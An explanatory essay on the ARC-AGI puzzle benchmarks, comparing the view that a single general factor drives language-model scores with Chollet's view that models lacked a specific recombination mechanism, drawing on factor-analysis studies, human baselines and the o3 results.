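# What the ARC-AGI results show about general-factor and missing-ingredient views of AI progress

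## The ARC-AGI tests and what they were built to measure

ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle tests for people and AI systems. François Chollet, then at Google, published the first in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now runs the series. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids turning into other grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People can solve many of these puzzles without practice, but for years language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly failed to solve them.

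The failure was odd because the same models were improving fast at language, coding and mathematics, a contrast that *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) points out. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 0% on the public puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developers had scaled language models up more than 10,000-fold by early 2024. GPT-4o, one of that year's leading models, still solved only 5% of a hidden set. The best score by any method, usually a specialised search program, had risen only from 20% to 33% in four years.

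People disagreed about why models did poorly on the puzzles. Some thought the puzzles were simply hard, and that models would solve them once their overall ability had grown enough, as had happened with other tests. Others thought the models lacked a specific mechanism that more growth of the same kind would never supply. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) took the second position with little hedging in *ARC Prize 2024*, arguing that AI systems had grown bigger and memorised more data while their generality had stayed roughly the same.

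### How a puzzle works

A task consists of a few solved examples, typically three, and usually one test grid. Every grid is a rectangle of coloured squares, at most 30 by 30, in up to ten colours. A language model typically receives it as rows of digits. The solver must infer the unstated rule from the examples, then build the answer grid by choosing its height, its width and the colour of every square. One wrong square makes the answer wrong. The current rules allow two attempts, down from three originally, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

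Here is a small invented task. Digits stand for colours and 0 for the empty background. Each input grid has its output underneath.

```
Example 1      Example 2      Example 3      Test

2 2 0 0        4 0 0 0        5 5 0 0        1 1 0 7
2 0 0 0        4 0 6 6        0 0 0 8        1 0 7 7
0 0 3 3        0 0 6 6        5 5 0 8        0 0 0 7
0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0        0 0 0 8        1 1 0 0

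2 2 2          6 6 6 6        8 8 8          ?
```

The first example fits several rules. The output's colour might be the one in the top left corner or the one that fills the most squares. The second example rules out the corner, because the corner is 4 and the output is 6. The third rules out the colour count, because 5 fills four squares and 8 only three, but the output is 8. A rule about objects fits all three examples. The output is the largest connected shape, with its squares laid out in a single row. In the test grid, colour 1 covers five squares in two separate pieces and colour 7 covers four squares in one piece, so the answer is a row of four 7s. A solver that counted the squares of each colour would wrongly answer with five 1s.

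Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks need one transformation of about this size. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but combines more demands in each task. Chollet and colleagues describe tasks in which several rules interact, or in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. In others, a cue in the grid determines how the rule applies, or shapes act as symbols whose meaning the solver must infer from the examples. The invented task would be harder, for example, if a red border meant "use the largest shape" and a blue one meant "use the smallest".

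### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet built the ARC-AGI puzzles around the definition of intelligence he proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet argued that even great skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because a developer can produce skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. An observer can infer some general ability from a person's skill at chess, because the person had to learn the game, but can't infer the same from a chess program's skill.

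The paper puts this into the mathematics of algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Without its weighting terms, and for a fixed level of skill, the formula averages one ratio over a range of tasks:

$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

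Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how much of the solution the system's practice doesn't explain. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is what it learns from practice. An ARC score measures only skill, so it is evidence about intelligence in Chollet's sense only as long as the test's design keeps priors and experience small and similar for all test-takers.

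To control the priors, Chollet drew on core knowledge theory, an account from developmental psychology of what infants seem to assume about the world before anyone teaches them. They seem to assume that objects hold together and persist, that some things are agents that pursue goals, that small quantities can grow, shrink and differ, and that space has distances, insides and outsides, and can contain symmetrical shapes. ARC tasks are supposed to require only this knowledge, so they contain no words, arrows or pictures of things like cats, and their quantities stay below about ten. The invented task above draws on objects and counting. Machines that lack this knowledge can try to learn it from a public training set.

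The experience is the handful of examples in each task. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether solvers can reuse the rules they infer, explains that "skill acquisition" means learning the rule of a single task, not a model's long training beforehand. That training could still let a language model get around the test, since it covers much of the web. To prevent this, Chollet made every task follow its own logic and kept the evaluation tasks unknown to both the system and its developers. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), unique tasks leave nothing to memorise, and a few examples are too little data for statistical pattern-matching. People also wrote most of the tasks by hand, because developers could have reverse-engineered a program that generated them.

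Chollet warned in 2019 that ARC's thousand tasks might overlap in their ideas, which would leave room for shortcuts. He also conceded that nobody had yet shown that ARC scores predict anything outside the test. Entrants found shortcuts in the first public contest, in 2020. The winner solved 20% of the hidden tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Together, the entries solved 49%, and most of the successful ones used variations on the same method. Nearly half the hidden tasks were therefore open to exhaustive search, which is not the fluid intelligence ARC was meant to measure. ARC Prize removed the tasks those entries had solved when it assembled ARC-AGI-2.

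### Who gets to see the tasks

Unique tasks protect a test only if solvers haven't seen them before, so ARC Prize sorts its tasks by who can see them. The public tasks and their answers are on the code-sharing site GitHub, and language models train on data from GitHub. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private tasks. The semi-private tasks are for testing hosted models, which are commercial systems that run on their developers' own computers. Testing a hosted model means sending it the tasks. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to retain any data, but it acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time, which is why it calls the set semi-private.

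ARC-AGI-1 has 400 easy public training tasks, 400 harder public evaluation tasks, 100 semi-private tasks (added in mid-2024) and 100 private tasks. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and 120 tasks in each of its public evaluation, semi-private and private sets.

Scores come from an offline competition and from a leaderboard of models that ARC Prize tests itself. In the competition, held on the data-science site Kaggle, each team submits its whole solver, which runs without an internet connection. In 2024 each entry had one graphics processor and 12 hours for 100 private tasks, or about $10 of computing. In 2025 it had four processors, or about $50 of computing, for 240 tasks. Winners have to publish their code. Hosted models cannot enter because they work only over the internet, so ARC Prize tests them on the semi-private set and will spend up to $10,000 on a run. A competition score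 and a leaderboard score can therefore differ because of budget alone. For ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize gives hosted models no web search and no means of running code. The model receives the task and returns a grid.

Scores on public tasks need even more caution. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, from June 2024, reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% on the public evaluation set and 14% on the semi-private one. Leaked answers in the training data might explain that drop, but the search program that won in 2020 fell further, from 39% to 17%, and it was not trained on web data. Either the public tasks were easier or the program's author had fitted it to them. ARC-AGI-2's designers balanced its evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them. They also had reason to create new tasks because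 the same 100 private tasks had been used in four competitions, and each of some 10,000 reported scores had given competitors a small hint about what those tasks contained.

### Three human baselines

Comparisons of models with "humans" on these puzzles use three different numbers.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that somebody solved | 98.8% of the public tasks (at least one person) | 100% (at least two people) |
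| Average tester | 64.2% (public evaluation set) | 60% |
| Panel's combined score, as ARC Prize lists it | 98% | 100% |
| Rough time per task | 30 seconds | 300 seconds |

The top row describes the tasks more than the people who tried them. LeGris and colleagues recruited 1,729 people online and had about ten of them try each of the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Only ten tasks went unsolved. The 100% for ARC-AGI-2 results from how the tasks were selected. ARC Prize tested candidate tasks on 407 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people solved within two attempts. At that stage, a person who got one test grid right was counted as solving the task, even if it had several. The figure shows that the tasks are solvable, but it would have been 100% however badly the typical tester did.

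Average scores describe people only loosely, because they depend on how the test is scored and how motivated the participants are. The 64.2% average for ARC-AGI-1 allows three attempts; with two, the number machines get, it falls to 60.2%. On the easier training tasks, the three-attempt average was 76.2%. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize listed 60% at launch, while the paper on the test gives 66% of attempted test grids, or 75% when averaged by task. In the online study of ARC-AGI-1, about a quarter of the people given evaluation tasks left before finishing, a third solved everything they tried and a sixth solved nothing. LeGris and colleagues therefore treat their average as a measure of what paid internet workers do at a given rate of pay, not of what people are capable of. The ARC-AGI-2 testers earned $5 for each task they solved in a 90-minute session, which gave them a reason to abandon hard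 puzzles.

A panel gets credit for every task that enough of its members solve. Two people tested the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and scored 97% and 98%; between them they solved all 100. When ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, it listed a "human panel" at 98% on the first test and 100% on the second. The 98% matches the better of the two individual scores, and the 100% follows from the rule for selecting tasks. By the designers' own account, people find ARC-AGI-2 harder, despite the higher panel score. The choice of baseline can also determine whether a model is reported as scoring above or below people. A model that scores 80% on ARC-AGI-2 is twenty points above the average tester and twenty points below the panel. The model's score and the average tester's both measure individual performance, while the panel's combines the results of several people.

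The times in the table come from *ARC-AGI-3* and are best read as orders of magnitude. LeGris and colleagues recorded 4 minutes 19 seconds per attempt on the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks and 6 minutes 39 seconds on the evaluation tasks, including time spent drawing the answer. They estimated that thinking alone took between one and two minutes. The ARC-AGI-2 testers, using a different interface, averaged 2.7 minutes per task. People seem to need more deliberate thought for the second test, but the times in these records don't differ tenfold.

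### Base models, reasoning models and test-time compute

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* separates base models from reasoning systems. A base model here is one that starts on the output grid as soon as it has read the task, as GPT-4.5 does. Elsewhere in the field, the phrase often means a model that has not yet been trained in conversation. A reasoning model has had further training, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end in a correct answer. It writes out its working at length before it answers, so it can try a rule, reject it if it fails on the second example, and try another. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were early reasoning models.

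Test-time compute is the computation a system spends on a problem after its training. A system uses more of it by reasoning for longer or by sampling many attempts and choosing among them. The amount can vary widely, even on a single task. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) found in *ARC Prize 2025* that on one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

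A score therefore means little unless the compute budget is also known. In 2024 Chollet and colleagues estimated that one existing method, in which GPT-4o wrote and debugged candidate programs for each puzzle, would reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 if it could try about 100 million programs per task, which would cost millions of dollars. They concluded that a score reflects both the method and its compute budget. Since March 2025 ARC Prize has published the cost per task beside each score.

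### The series so far

ARC-AGI-1 appeared in November 2019. In December 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 76% on the test's semi-private set, and 88% with far more computation. ARC-AGI-2 followed on 24 March 2025, when the best models could solve only a few percent of its tasks. By spring 2026 the top score was about 85%. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the static grids of the earlier versions with small interactive games that come without instructions. The leading models scored below 1% at first, but by September 2026 a model had scored 99.9% in one test setup.

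## The general-factor view

On the general-factor view, a language model's test scores depend mostly on one underlying ability, and scores on ARC-AGI lagged because its puzzles were harder for models than the questions in other tests. Models such as GPT-4o were below the level of ability at which models start to solve these puzzles, but they weren't missing any particular ingredient.

The idea comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of mental tests. The figure is usually higher for language models.

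### How factor analysis finds a common factor

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The analyst rescales every column to the same average and spread, so that easy and hard tests count equally, and computes the correlation between each pair of columns. The analyst then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. This sum is the first principal component, and a test's weight in it is its loading. If the loadings are all positive and about the same size, the component is close to a plain average of the tests, and researchers interpret it as a general factor. Factor analysis in the strict sense also separates out the variation specific to each test, but researchers use it to look for the same kind of pattern.

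Each rescaled column has a variance of 1, so five tests have a total variance of 5. The first component would capture about 1 of the 5, or 20%, if the tests had nothing in common, and all 5 if they separated the models in exactly the same way. Krakauer analysed 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, and found that the first component had a variance of 4.5, or 90% of the total.

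### What the studies found

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, an early and influential paper. They found that a few dimensions of capability accounted for the models' performance, and that families of models differed only in how efficiently they turned training computation into capability. Several abilities that had seemed to emerge abruptly followed smooth S-shaped curves, which they could predict from smaller models. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests. The study predates reasoning models.

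Later work covers more models and harder tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten widely used tests, which supported a single factor accounting for 75% of the variation. In *Benchmark correlations*, the research organisation Epoch AI compared 17 tests two at a time. The median correlation between models' rankings was 0.79 for two tests from the same category and 0.68 for two from different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics test.

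*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) is the study that bears most directly on ARC-AGI. It uses public scores for 84 models on 133 tests, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Developers report only some tests for each model, so 77% of the table of scores was empty. In the largest blocks without gaps, the first component captured between 78% and 90% of the variation. The researchers then estimated the missing scores and analysed the whole table. All 133 tests loaded on the first component in the same direction and with similar weights, so both ARC-AGI tests rose and fell with the rest. A second, smaller component separated coding and long-document tasks from competition mathematics and web search.

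| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variation on the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, blocks without gaps | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78–90% |
| Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* | those with at least 8 scores | tests from 2023 onwards | about 50% |

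The percentages depend heavily on which models are tested. A sample that ranges from tiny models to the best ones will show a strong common factor almost regardless of what the tests measure. Small samples can also produce very high correlations, and the block with 13 tests contained only six models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give the example of a test of office work and a test of web search that correlated at 0.99, but only five models, all leading ones, had scores on both. Epoch AI's lower figure comes from a sparser table whose gaps its analysts filled by estimation, and its cut-off date excluded ARC-AGI-1.

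### One ability, one threshold per test

Factor analysis needs models that have been run on the same tests, but few models released years apart have been, because old tests become too easy to separate new models and old models score zero on new tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by linking tests through the models that were run on more than one. The index includes 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. That paper applied the method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, including ARC-AGI-1.

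The method borrows a formula from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different exams:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}}$$

Here P is a model's predicted score on a test, as a share of full marks. The model's ability, θ, is the same for every test. The test's difficulty, d, is the ability at which the predicted score is 50%, and the slope, a, is how quickly scores rise with ability around that point. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the table of scores, without using release dates or figures for training computation.

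Suppose a test has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 3, and models gain one unit of ability at a time.

| Ability θ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Every step in ability is the same size, but the middle two add 38 points each to the score and the outer two add only 10 each. Anyone following only this test would see years of near-zero scores, then a sharp rise, then a plateau. Early progress would barely show, because models with abilities of 0 and 1 should score 0.2% and 2%, a difference of about two tasks on a 100-task set. The rise from GPT-3's 0% to GPT-4o's 5% on ARC-AGI-1 could therefore reflect a large gain in ability. The later jump alone is not evidence that developers had added a missing mechanism.

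ARC-AGI-1 has an unusually steep curve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares it with WeirdML, a machine-learning test of the same estimated difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points on the index for WeirdML, but only about 13 for ARC-AGI-1. The index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. If the best models had gained those 20 points at a constant pace, they would have gained 13 in about nine months.

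Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a measure of how widely the tasks in a test differ in difficulty. If most tasks are about equally hard, models start to solve most of them at about the same time. ARC-AGI's scoring may add to this effect, because a grid with even one wrong square counts as wrong. A model that got each square right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would solve 13% of 100-square grids. At 99.9% accuracy per square, it would solve 90%.

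A steep curve is ambiguous, though, because Epoch AI estimates its slope from the same scores the slope is supposed to explain. If, just as their models reached 145 points, developers had added a mechanism that ARC-AGI required, scores would also have risen sharply there and the fitted curve would look just as steep.

### The residual test

To separate the two explanations, one has to look at ARC-AGI alongside other tests. If a single ability drives the scores, a model's ARC-AGI score should follow from its scores elsewhere. An analyst can estimate the model's ability without using ARC-AGI, read the expected ARC-AGI score off the curve, and subtract it from the actual one:

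$$\text{residual} = \text{actual score} - \text{score predicted from other tests}$$

The general-factor view implies that residuals scatter around zero. If strong models kept falling far below their predicted scores, they would probably be missing something that ARC-AGI requires and other tests don't. The view also implies that ARC-AGI scores will rise without methods built for ARC-AGI. Training on similar puzzles might raise ARC-AGI scores without raising other scores much, producing a positive residual.

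Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, has 130 points on the index, and Epoch AI's curve for ARC-AGI-1 gives an expected score of about 4% at that level. ARC Prize measured 14% on the semi-private set, so the residual is about +10 points. This suggests that one of the leading models of mid-2024 did slightly better on ARC-AGI-1 than its general ability implied. But a single model is weak evidence, and the comparison isn't a clean test, because the index uses ARC-AGI-1 results to estimate ability and the curve relies heavily on later models.

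Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a cleaner version of this test on their whole table. They hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the other half, with a median error of 4.6 points. They also predicted scores for 27 models using only data from models released earlier and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 4.8 points with five of those scores and 2.6 with ten. Both figures count the revealed scores as perfect predictions, so they understate the error. Even so, a few of a model's scores are clearly enough to predict the rest fairly closely.

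These are medians over all tests, and the evidence on whether ARC-AGI is an exception is mixed. When the researchers searched for the five tests that best predict all the others, the search chose ARC-AGI-1, two science and knowledge exams, a very hard general exam and a programming-contest rating. ARC-AGI-1 may have been chosen because it is informative about general ability. But the search counted any chosen test as perfectly predicted, which favours tests that are hard to predict from the rest. One search chose both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and the researchers attributed this to the tests measuring something with "no good substitute" elsewhere in the table. Even so, each ARC-AGI test correlates at 0.85 or more with at least one other test, though that may be the other ARC-AGI test.

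On this evidence, ARC-AGI scores partly reflect the common factor and partly vary independently of it. A fairer test would track the residuals as scores rise, which is possible for ARC-AGI-2.

### Does the factor only reflect shared growth?

Newer models do better on nearly every test because their developers had more computation, more data and more practice. Any two quantities that grow over the same years will correlate, even if they are unrelated. A critic can therefore accept every percentage in the table above and still deny that a common ability explains them.

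Krakauer tested this by removing the trend. For each of his five tests, he fitted a straight line to scores against release dates and kept only each model's distance above or below it. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in each test, so the critic is partly right. But the first component still captured 77% of the remaining variation, compared with 90% of the original variation. Every pair of tests also still correlated positively, meaning that models that scored well for their date on one test tended to do so on the others. This is modest evidence, because it covers only 19 models and includes no ARC-AGI scores, but it counts against time alone as the explanation.

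Controlling for release date still leaves differences in computation, since a company may release a small model and a large one on the same day. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier factor studies that included model size. In one, size accounted for 25% of the variation in a general factor. In the other, the most important of three factors correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

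These results fit the general-factor view, which holds that a single ability grows with model size and raises every score. But they would look the same if many separate abilities all improved with size. When discussing humans, Krakauer distinguishes the factor as a statistical summary, which few dispute, from the factor as a cause, which psychologists have argued about for a century.

### One ability, or many improvements at once?

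Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and developers who raise it get better results everywhere. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers improve each one separately. Progress in mathematics and coding would eventually raise ARC-AGI scores in the deep world, while in the contingent world somebody would have to work on ARC-AGI or something very like it.

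Epoch AI's analysis slightly supports the contingent world. The largest pattern after the general factor, which its analysts jokingly called "Claudiness," was that Anthropic's Claude models were better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than their overall level implied. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the gains had not fully carried over to other skills. The analysts called this weak evidence because the pattern was only borderline significant.

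Defenders of the general-factor view can cite *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which compared nine recent tests on which at least one major company had reported scores with ten on which none had. If developers had to work on each improvement separately, models should do better on the tests that companies report. Models' estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on those tests, or about two months of progress, but random splits of the tests often produced differences nearly as large. This suggests that gains carry over to tests that developers aren't targeting. It doesn't settle the matter for ARC-AGI-1, which was too old for the comparison, and developers could also train on a skill without reporting a score for it.

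Epoch AI suggests testing this more directly by finding a test of something unusual that models haven't seen in training and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what models have seen. People also tend to notice the tests on which leading models do badly, so the famous examples are a biased sample. ARC-AGI is a natural candidate because its tasks are hidden and its rules are unfamiliar, but the same bias applies to it, since it became famous partly because models failed it.

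### A new training method inside the factor

The formula has no term for how a model acquired its ability. When developers introduce a better training method and scores rise together, the fit assigns the new models a higher θ.

Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.35 units of ability a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. Anyone extending the earlier trend in September 2024 would have predicted too little progress, and every model that set a new high after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Attributing a reasoning model's ARC-AGI score to its higher general ability is accurate as a description, but it doesn't show whether the model improved through more of the same kind of growth as before or because reinforcement learning supplied something that earlier models lacked. The numbers are therefore also consistent with Chollet's view that the earlier kind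 of growth would never be enough.

The defenders' best reply is that the new training also raised scores in mathematics, science and coding. A method that improves nearly everything is a source of general ability, and nobody had to design it for ARC-AGI's coloured grids. This reply is reasonable, but defenders who allow for new methods can no longer claim that scaling up the existing ones would have been enough. They can still claim that a new method should raise ARC-AGI scores by about as much as the benchmark's curve implies, which can be tested using the residuals.

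Reasoning models may also have weakened the common factor. Krakauer found that the first component on a set of four tests captured 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. He acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a decline. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a much larger sample and found reasoning models easier to predict than the others.

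### Abilities that no model has

Factor analysis works on differences between models, so it does not detect what they have in common. The *ADELE technical blog* raises a similar objection, that an ability shared by most models of a generation will not explain any of the variation among them. The same is true of an ability they all lack. While every model scored close to zero on ARC-AGI, the test contributed almost nothing to the variation, and a single factor would have fitted the table of scores well however serious the deficit was. Strong factors in data from before 2024 therefore do little to explain why ARC-AGI scores lagged.

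Adding people to the table reveals such a deficit. Many people do fairly well on ARC-AGI but score near chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models have shown the reverse pattern. A single θ cannot rank people and models correctly on both tests. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one and includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and a visual physics test came out as the purest measures of one ability, which the analysts named fluid intelligence. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did.

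The result is less secure than it sounds. Only 6% of the table's cells contained scores, and repeated runs produced the same four abilities only after the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that each new release tends to improve on the last. The four abilities may also fit better than a single index partly because the data include people, whose profile is so different from the models'. If so, the result doesn't show how closely ARC-AGI scores follow scores on other tests among models alone.

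The general-factor view is compatible with a separate fluid ability. Psychologists usually describe human intelligence as a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top and broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge beneath it. People who are strong in one of these abilities tend to be strong in the other, though not equally. If the same hierarchy applies to AI models, ARC-AGI scores should rise as other scores do, but the hierarchy doesn't determine how far behind they may trail. Models could overtake people in science and continue to lag behind them in fluid abstraction.

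## The missing-ingredient view and its two forms

The missing-ingredient view holds that language models failed at ARC-AGI because they lacked a specific mechanism. Chollet is its best-known defender. He argued for it in June 2024 in an hour-and-a-half interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Patel spent the interview asking him why bigger models wouldn't solve the puzzles anyway.

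Six months later OpenAI's o3 solved most of ARC-AGI-1, and the missing-ingredient view now has two forms. On the first, reasoning models such as o3 supplied the missing mechanism. On the second, they still lack something, so a gap between people and machines persists even after a score has risen. ARC Prize has argued for both. They are compatible but lead to different expectations about later tests.

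### A store of small programs

Chollet describes a language model as a store of small programs. A program here is any procedure that turns an input into an output, such as adding two numbers or putting a sentence into the past tense. The model learns these programs from human text during training, and they exist only as numerical patterns inside the network. Given a prompt, the model fetches the program that fits best and applies it. Chollet called this "memorize, fetch, apply" in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

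Chollet thinks models do more than repeat text. A model has limited room, so it has to compress what it learns by storing pieces that many programs can share. He agreed with Patel that this produces some real generalisation. For example, a model that has learned to add can add numbers it has never seen. But he thinks such generalisation extends only a short way beyond the training data. When no stored program fits a task, the solver has to build a new one from the pieces it has. Chollet calls this program synthesis, or recombination, and thought the language models of 2024 were very poor at it.

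The invented task about the largest shape shows what Chollet has in mind. To solve it, you find the connected shapes, count the squares in each, pick the largest and lay it out in a row. The computer code used to train a model contains each of these steps many times, but probably never combined into one procedure. Chollet argues that nearly all ARC tasks are like this. Their solutions can be written as short, simple Python programs, so a system that could build even simple new programs should solve them. Models with far more knowledge than any child couldn't solve them, and he concluded that they were unable to recombine their knowledge.

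His other example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of three, "cat" becomes "fdw". Chollet said that models could manage shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed at nine. A shift of nine is no harder than three for anyone who knows the general procedure, so the models seemed to have stored particular cases. He gave no figures, and he was describing the models of the time.

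Patel suggested a simpler explanation, that models had trouble seeing the puzzles because they receive each grid as a string of digits, which a person would struggle with too. Chollet replied that a model trained further on some ARC tasks can solve small variations of them, so it can evidently read the grids and carry out the procedure. This shows that the digit format doesn't always prevent models from solving the puzzles. It is weaker evidence about models without the extra training, because that training could have taught them to read grids as well as to solve particular tasks.

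Chollet's remedy was to combine program search with neural networks. A program search, like the one that won the 2020 contest, can find a general rule from two or three examples, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Entrants typically wrote 100 to 200 operations for the search to combine. With 150, there are about 500 million possible sequences of four steps. Neural networks need far more examples to learn from, but they can make quick, rough judgements. Chollet wanted to use a network to narrow the search to the most promising next steps. If it picked five at each point and the right one was always among them, the search would have only 625 sequences to check.

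### Whether scale would have been enough

Patel thought that models were already on a continuous path towards this kind of ability. Later models could do the grade-school mathematics that GPT-2 couldn't. On coding tests, a model's success rate on a problem might rise from one in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred, then one in ten, and the test was soon saturated. He asked why ARC should be any different. Chollet answered that GPT-4 had more skills than its predecessors but generalised no further, and that the rest was an empirical question.

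The two also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Patel cited a demonstration in which Google's Gemini 1.5 was given a dictionary and a grammar book for a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and could then translate into it. The language wasn't in the training data, so this looked like learning something new on the spot. Chollet assumed that the model had found a template in its training data and reused it. Patel objected that nobody would say a child who could solve any algebra problem had memorised algebra. Patel had a point, because Chollet had no independent evidence that such a template existed and had inferred it from his theory of how models work.

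Chollet replied that people memorise procedures too, and that most schooling consists of this, but that they can also cope when no memorised procedure fits. He conceded that memory alone can automate almost anything in a domain that doesn't change. But it fails in general because the possible tasks are unlimited and the world changes every day, so no training set can include everything a system will meet. He applied the same reasoning to his own test, saying that someone who generated hundreds of millions of ARC-like tasks could probably score very highly on it by brute force.

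Late in the interview the disagreement narrowed. The optimists Patel knew agreed that larger models wouldn't be enough on their own. They expected developers to add more test-time compute, along with reinforcement learning that rewarded lines of reasoning ending in correct answers. They thought this would be fairly straightforward, because the large model already contained the knowledge to reason with, and would happen within a couple of years. Chollet thought these additions were "the hard part" and that scaling up the memory was easy.

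Three months later, OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained in much the way these optimists described. They were right about the training method and, if anything, too cautious about the timing. Chollet had doubted that a language model would reach 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year, but o3 passed that mark in six months with a very large compute budget. He had also said that such a score would count only if the developers hadn't trained the model on material that anticipated the test, and OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on part of the public training set. Still, he and the optimists had agreed that the base models of the time needed something added, and the outcome supported this view.

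### The first form: reasoning models can recombine

Chollet accepted o3's score as a real advance. He wrote in ARC Prize's analysis that to adapt to something new, a system needs both a stock of reusable programs and the ability to combine them into a new one. He concluded that the o-series models had added this second ability to the stock of programs that language models had long had. He also took the result as proof that scaling alone had failed, reasoning that putting more computation into GPT-4 could not have produced such a score.

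The best evidence for this comes from base models, which OpenAI and others didn't train to reason. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the latest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, more than a year after o3 had solved most of it. Developers had kept improving base models in the meantime. If general ability of the earlier kind had been enough, some base model should have reached the threshold by then.

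Chollet also proposed an explanation of how o3 works, which he labeled as speculation. Before answering, a reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought. Chollet regards each chain as a program in ordinary language, a list of steps that the model then carries out. He suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains, with a second model judging which ones look promising. He compared this to Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero uses to explore possible moves. The search follows a line of play for a while, estimates how good the position is, and puts more effort into the better lines.

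On the invented task, such a system might begin with the rule "use the colour that fills the most squares." The judge would lower this rule's score after the third example, and the system would go back to an earlier branch and try "use the largest shape."

Chollet's main evidence was that o3 could use tens of millions of tokens on a single task. But the test records that ARC Prize published alongside his analysis show that o3 made 6 attempts at each task in the low-compute setting and 1,024 in the high-compute one. It averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both, so the huge totals came from repeating the task many times. Each attempt could still have contained a hidden search, but the totals don't show that it did.

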